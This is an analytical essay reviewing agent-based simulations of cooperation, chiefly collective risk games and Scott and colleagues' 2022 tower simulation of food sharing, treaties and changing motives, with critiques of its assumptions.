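A danger that grows less readily can be worse for cooperation. When Liu and colleagues let the risk rise only if fewer than one third contributed, every path in their example led to collapse. A contribution is most likely to be decisive when 40 per cent of the population contribute. While the share is above that level, losing contributors makes each remaining contribution more valuable, which helps cooperation recover. Once it is below 40 per cent, a further fall makes contributing less worthwhile, which reduces contributions even more.

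Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, also let the cost of contributing rise when the risk was high or few people contributed. Some settings had three stable outcomes: total collapse, cooperation at a low cost and cooperation at a high cost. The starting conditions determined which one the population reached. Requiring more contributors per group raised the share who contributed once cooperation was established, but it also reduced the range of starting conditions that led to cooperation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a temporary subsidy could be enough to move a population out of a bad state. If this holds for the village, an early loan or levy could matter more than a later one.

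These models make it more plausible that feedback can either save or ruin a group. But their populations are infinite and nobody dies, so their thresholds are shares of willing contributors rather than numbers of survivors. They also have no governance, trading or forecasting, so they cannot confirm how Scott and Pitt's mechanisms interact.

### Does a group need reflection?

Scott and Pitt conclude that collective self-government needs some reflection, in which a group examines how its own rules and mechanisms are working so that it can change them. For example, in the village with the poor forecast, the villagers averaged their estimates as agreed and the government collected the amount needed according to the forecast, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the two processes worked well together.

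Pitt and colleagues had already argued for such a process in *Algorithmic reflexive governance for socio-techno-ecological systems* (2020), a position paper on conservation and the climate emergency. They proposed writing deliberation as algorithms so that an institution could examine itself. The group would also discuss how well its discussions were working and periodically review even arrangements that seemed stable. Such reviews matter in a survival game because a levy that was enough for five small storms can look sound but fall short in a large one.

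The 2023 experiments suggest a need for reflection but do not test it, because reflection is not one of the three mechanisms. A test would give two sets of groups the same mechanisms and let only one set review them, say every five rounds. Each review would use some time or resources. The closest evidence from the Imperial group is the bicycle model, but its programmers had written the useful amendment in advance.

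Reflection could also do harm. Suppose storms of 60 and 140 are equally likely in every round. A group that always resets its forecast to match the last storm will build a wall 80 units too small a quarter of the time, while a group that always builds for 140 will be safe. A group that reviews its rule after every storm may mistake bad luck for a bad rule, but a group that waits for more evidence may not survive long enough to use it.

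### Hand-written agents and chosen numbers

Agents with programmed habits may need a formal mechanism where people would manage by watching each other, so the experiments could underestimate how well people cooperate without one. The experiments could also overestimate how well a mechanism works if the agents never resent a levy or distrust a forecast.

One alternative is to let strategies compete, as Fernández Domingos and colleagues did in a model with five: giving nothing, giving 2 units every round, giving 4 units every round, giving when others did not, and giving when others did. Players copied successful strategies. When the deadline was uncertain, giving when others gave became the most common of the strategies that involved giving. The modellers chose the five strategies but did not decide in advance which would succeed.

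But competition does not always lead to the best outcome. Hagel and colleagues also simulated players who copied successful contributors, and the resulting contributions largely matched their equations' predictions. When the first contributions barely improved the payoff, however, cooperation was very difficult to start from nothing. A group of agents can therefore fail to reach a good arrangement even if it would be stable once reached.

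Blackledge and colleagues made the enemies in their pit stronger so that groups would not win easily whatever the length of the sanctions. This was reasonable, because a game that every group wins cannot show which rule is better. But the level a group reaches then depends partly on how hard the experimenters made the game, so comparisons between rules are more informative than the levels themselves. Similarly, the existence of a critical mass in the 2023 model is a more general result than any particular number of survivors.

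Results with three mechanisms do not show that adding more would keep helping. Three mechanisms form three pairs that can interfere with each other, while six would form fifteen.

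## Where the rules come from: the tower simulation of 2022

In the 2023 model, the programmers build in governance, trading and forecasting. In the tower simulation of 2022, Scott and colleagues asked how strangers with no rules and no authority over them could form an institution. Their agents begin with only a temperament and the ability to make agreements with their neighbours.

### One platform of food a day

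The setting comes from *The Platform* (*El Hoyo*), a 2019 film about prisoners in a tower. Each day a platform full of food starts at the top floor and stops at every floor on its way down. The prisoners can eat as much as they want while it is at their floor, but they can't save any for later. Every so often the prison moves them all to random floors, so someone who eats first one month may get nothing the next.

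The simulation has one agent on each floor, and agents can talk only to those directly above and below. When an agent dies, the program replaces it with a new one, so the tower never falls below a critical mass. The experiments therefore measure how many agents die rather than whether the group dies out.

An agent that is not in immediate danger gains health from food by the formula

new health = current health + w(1 − e^(−food/τ)),

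where w is the gap between the "weak" level and full health, and τ sets how quickly extra food loses its value. The table uses values chosen for illustration, with a weak level of 40, full health of 100 (so w = 60) and τ = 10.

| Food eaten | Health gained | Gained from the last 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 46.6 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 51.9 | 5.3 |

Twenty units of food give one agent 51.9 points of health, but four agents eating 5 units each would gain 94.4 points in total. An agent also needs more food to stay at a higher level of health, because at the end of each day it loses b + s(health − weak level). If b is 5 and s is 0.2, an agent at 90 loses 15 points and an agent at 45 loses 6, so the healthier one needs nearly three times as much food to make up the loss.

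An agent below the weak level is in danger, and it dies if it stays there for too many days. Two units of food bring it back up to the weak level, and anything more it eats that day is wasted. A day's supply of 100 units could therefore rescue 50 agents, so a tower of 100 agents can survive if each eats 2 units every other day.

### Four motives, and what hunger does to them

Scott and colleagues place each agent on a scale from 0, pure altruism, to 10, pure narcissism. The scale has four types, which differ in how much they eat:

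- An altruist takes nothing.
- A collectivist eats only when in danger, and then only what it needs to survive.
- A selfish agent takes what it needs to stay healthy.
- A narcissist takes as much as it can.

Each collectivist is also programmed to pick a random number of days to wait in danger before eating. This coordinates them without communication, so they don't all come to the platform on the same day.

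In some experiments hardship changes an agent's motive. The program calculates one score that rises as health falls and another that is higher on lower floors, and it combines them into a predicted motive. The agent's motive then moves part of the way towards the prediction, depending on its "stubbornness". If an agent's motive is 3 and the prediction is 8, the motive moves to 4 with a stubbornness of 0.8, or to 7 with 0.2. A separate limit stops the motive from drifting too far from the one the agent was born with.

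Scott and colleagues explain stubbornness by saying that a change of character should take several similar experiences. But in their experiments on mixed populations they set stubbornness to 0.2, so those agents make four fifths of the change in one step. The direction of the change is also an assumption, and they suggest that future agents might instead become more altruistic under hardship.

### Eight steps to a signature

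A treaty in this simulation is an agreement between two agents that limits how much food they take under a stated condition, for a fixed number of days. The agents choose from a list that the programmers wrote:

| Treaty | Condition | Limit | Who can propose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Health is above 60% of the maximum | Take nothing | Selfish agents |
| T2 | Health is at or above the weak level | Take nothing | Collectivists |
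| T3 | Health is below the weak level | Take at most 2 units | Collectivists |

Altruists and narcissists never sign. An agent of either other type that receives a proposal goes through eight steps:

1. It checks that its trust in the proposer is above a threshold.
2. It checks that the treaty is compatible with those it has already signed.
3. It uses its memory of past meals to estimate its short-term and long-term utility, a measure of how much it values the food it expects.
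4. It magnifies any negative result, because people generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.
5. It works out the utility of the food it could take under the treaty.
6. It subtracts the utility of not signing from the utility of signing.
7. It weighs the short-term benefit against the long-term one.
8. It signs if the total is positive.

The weighting in step 7 depends on how long the agent expects to stay on its floor. If it expects to stay d days and the treaty lasts L days, the short-term benefit is weighted by d/L and the long-term benefit by 1 − d/L. Suppose an agent on a high floor would lose 4 points of utility in the short term and gain 2 in the long term from a 60-day treaty. If it expects to stay another 30 days, the total is −1 and it refuses. If it expects to stay another 15, the total is +0.5 and it signs. The total is zero at 20 days, so this agent accepts restraint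 only when it expects to lose its good position sooner than that. An agent in danger of dying ignores the long-term benefit.

The utility function in step 3 differs by agent type. For a narcissist, more food is always better. A selfish agent's utility rises until it has the amount it wants, then declines, reaching zero again at four times that amount. In the steps as Scott and colleagues list them, an agent compares only its own meals with and without the treaty. It does not count the food that its neighbour's restraint would leave on the platform, although that is the usual reason to make such an agreement. An agent is therefore most likely to sign a treaty that asks for roughly what it would have done anyway.

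For the trust check, each agent keeps a number for its link with each agent it has dealt with, and its decisions about treaties change that number. The check only narrows the choice of partners, since every agent keeps its word and there are no cheats to guard against.

### What happened in the tower

Most runs had 100 agents and 100 units of food, and lasted 60 days with a reshuffle after day 30. Scott and colleagues averaged each result over 30 runs. Motives were fixed in experiments A and B and could change in C and D.

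| Experiment | Population at the start | Treaties available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All altruists | T1, T2 | Everyone starves at the same time, and so do their replacements |
| A2 | All collectivists | T1, T2 | Almost nobody dies |
| A3 | All selfish | T1, T2 | Fewer deaths than among narcissists |
| A4 | All narcissists | T1, T2 | Many deaths every ten days |
| B1 | 40% collectivist, 40% selfish, 10% each of the others | T1, T2 | Worse than B2 |
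| B2 | 80% collectivist, 20% selfish | T1, T2 | Better than B1 |
| C1 | As B1 | T1, T2 | Worse than C2 |
| C2 | As B1 | None, and no communication | Better than C1 |
| C3 | As B1 | T1, T2, T3 | Better than C1 |
| D1 | All collectivists | T1, T2 | Many deaths, as in C1 |
| D2 | All collectivists | T1, T2, T3 | Few deaths and stable motives |

The altruists in A1 die even though the platform is full of food. The narcissists in A4 die because those on the upper floors leave nothing for the rest. The collectivists do best, but they are always close to starving because they eat only when they are in danger.

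Treaties made little difference in B, because the agents signed only those that matched their habits. They began to matter in C, where an agent could sign as a collectivist and then become a narcissist while the treaty still bound it.

This is also how the first two treaties caused harm. Under T2, a hungry agent that has turned narcissistic must refuse food as long as it is at or above the weak level. Its health falls until the treaty no longer applies, and it then takes all it can, even though anything beyond 2 units is useless to it at that point. Without the treaty, the agent would have eaten earlier, when extra food still did it some good. If each such agent took 20 units, the day's food would rescue five agents instead of fifty. The treaty probably also makes many agents reach the danger level together, which would explain why the group's welfare in C1 drops sharply every ten days.

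T3 closes this gap by limiting a weak agent to the 2 units it can use. The effect was large in D, where the scale on the graph of deaths goes up to 600 without T3 but only to 60 with it. The population in D1 also swung between mostly collectivist and mostly selfish, as hunger made agents selfish and new collectivists replaced the dead. With T3, the mix of motives became stable.

These comparisons don't separate all the causes. C2 removes communication as well as treaties, so either could explain the gap between C1 and C2, although the account of wasted food points to the treaties. C3 adds T3 to the other two treaties, and no experiment tests T3 alone. T3 might do just as well without T2, the treaty that pushes agents into danger.

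The starting population in D is also uncertain. The text describes it as all collectivists, but the table of experiments in the workshop version of the paper lists it as all altruists. The text is probably right. It attributes D2's success to treaties that agents signed while they were collectivists, and altruists would have signed no treaties and eaten nothing until hunger changed them. The program also replaced the dead in D1 with collectivists.

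Deaths are a better guide to these results than the paper's measure of welfare. Let q be the number of days an agent has spent in danger, divided by the number it can survive, and let R stand for the food available to it. When R is at least q, the agent's score is

0.2q + 0.1(R − q).

If R is 1, an agent in no danger scores 0.1 and an agent on its last day scores 0.2. Scott and colleagues wanted to reward agents that eat only when they need to, but the formula also gives a high score to an agent that starves with food in front of it. So even though every agent in the all-altruist tower died, its welfare was positive throughout.

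In D2 the population became more collectivist at the reshuffle on day 30, which may be a side effect of the code. An agent estimates the depth of the tower from the lowest floor it has visited. Before the first reshuffle that is its own floor, so the formula, read literally, gives even an agent at the top the full score for being at the bottom. After the reshuffle, agents that have moved up get a lower score and drift back towards collectivism, whether or not they are eating better.

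### Promises that nobody can break

T3's success depends on agents keeping promises that no longer suit them. Scott and colleagues report that selfish and even narcissistic agents in D2 followed the treaties they had signed as collectivists. The program did not allow them to break the treaties, so the simulation assumes the enforcement that real groups have to provide for themselves.

This matters more for T2 than for T3. T3 would be fairly easy to keep even without enforcement, since a weak agent gains no health by eating more than 2 units. Only an agent that wanted to harm the others, or did not know the limit, would have a reason to break it. T2 is much harder to keep because it requires an agent to go hungry when food that would improve its health is available. If agents could cheat, T2 would probably collapse first, and in C1 its collapse might even save lives.

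The simulation does not test renewal either. Treaties last two reshuffle periods, or 60 days, which is the length of a whole run, so an agent that signs as a collectivist on the first day never has to decide again, even if it has since become a narcissist. Agents also have little data to forecast with, because in so short a run they have no past reshuffle period to average in the first half and only one in the second.

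The agents therefore play a limited part in making the rules. They decide whether to adopt a treaty and pass it on to agents up to five floors above or below, but they do not write it. The programmers chose the limit of 2 units in T3 knowing that this was exactly what a weak agent could use. If agents had to discover this number themselves, many might die before they found it. Scott and colleagues suggest tuning the terms of treaties in later work, which would come closer to showing that rules can arise from nothing.

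### How thick is the veil?

Scott and colleagues compare the tower to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to care how the poor live. The prisoners are in a similar position before each reshuffle. Scott and colleagues conclude that the stable societies in the simulation lend Rawls's theory some psychological and sociological plausibility.

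The comparison is strained because Rawls introduced the veil to stop people from bargaining on the strength of their present position, while the agents know their current floor and their own health, and their motives shape how they value food. Only their future floor is hidden, and step 7 gives it less weight the longer they expect to stay where they are. In the example above, an agent with 30 days left on a good floor refused a treaty that it would have signed with 15 days left.

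Rawls argued that people behind the veil would pay special attention to the worst position they might end up in, whereas the tower's agents weigh outcomes by how often they have experienced them. An agent that has been lucky so far will therefore give too little weight to the bottom floors. The simulation is better evidence for the more modest idea that people accept limits more readily when they expect to change places. Even this result follows largely from the formula the programmers wrote for weighing benefits. Scott and colleagues also say it remains open whether their agents reach the best social contract.

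### From the tower to later work

The bicycle model of 2024 includes several features that the tower simulation left out. Its riders can exclude anyone who breaks an agreement. Scott and colleagues describe a "balloon debate" in which a rider may have to argue for its own place or for another's removal. They also describe a "veil of (decreasing) ignorance", which hides the riders' characters from each other rather than their own future positions. A rider takes a risk when it first joins a group, but can rely on its companions more safely as it sees how they behave.

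Enforcement is still partly assumed in the bicycle model, where the server that runs the simulation can check decisions against the agreed rules. Scott and colleagues count it as an advantage that no agent can pressure the server into a wrong ruling. This works in software, but a village would have to create such a referee from among its own members. A referee that nobody can influence is also close to the outside authority that a cooperative survival game is supposed to lack. The pit game of Blackledge and colleagues relies less on outside authority, since its leaders are players.

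Scott and Pitt have since moved towards other questions. Their joint papers of 2024 include one on leadership in collective action and another on how self-organisation scales, according to dblp's list of Pitt's publications, *Jeremy V. Pitt*. In *A Full-Stack Platform Architecture for Self-Organised Social Coordination*, Scott and Pitt (2025) want local communities to run their own online platforms instead of depending on a few large companies. They built two trial versions, one for regular sports and one for group study. Communities can adapt such a platform with plug-ins, small programs that add functions for a particular purpose. Human members could write a rule that no programmer had listed in advance, and they could break it. They can also leave a badly run group, unlike the prisoners in the tower.
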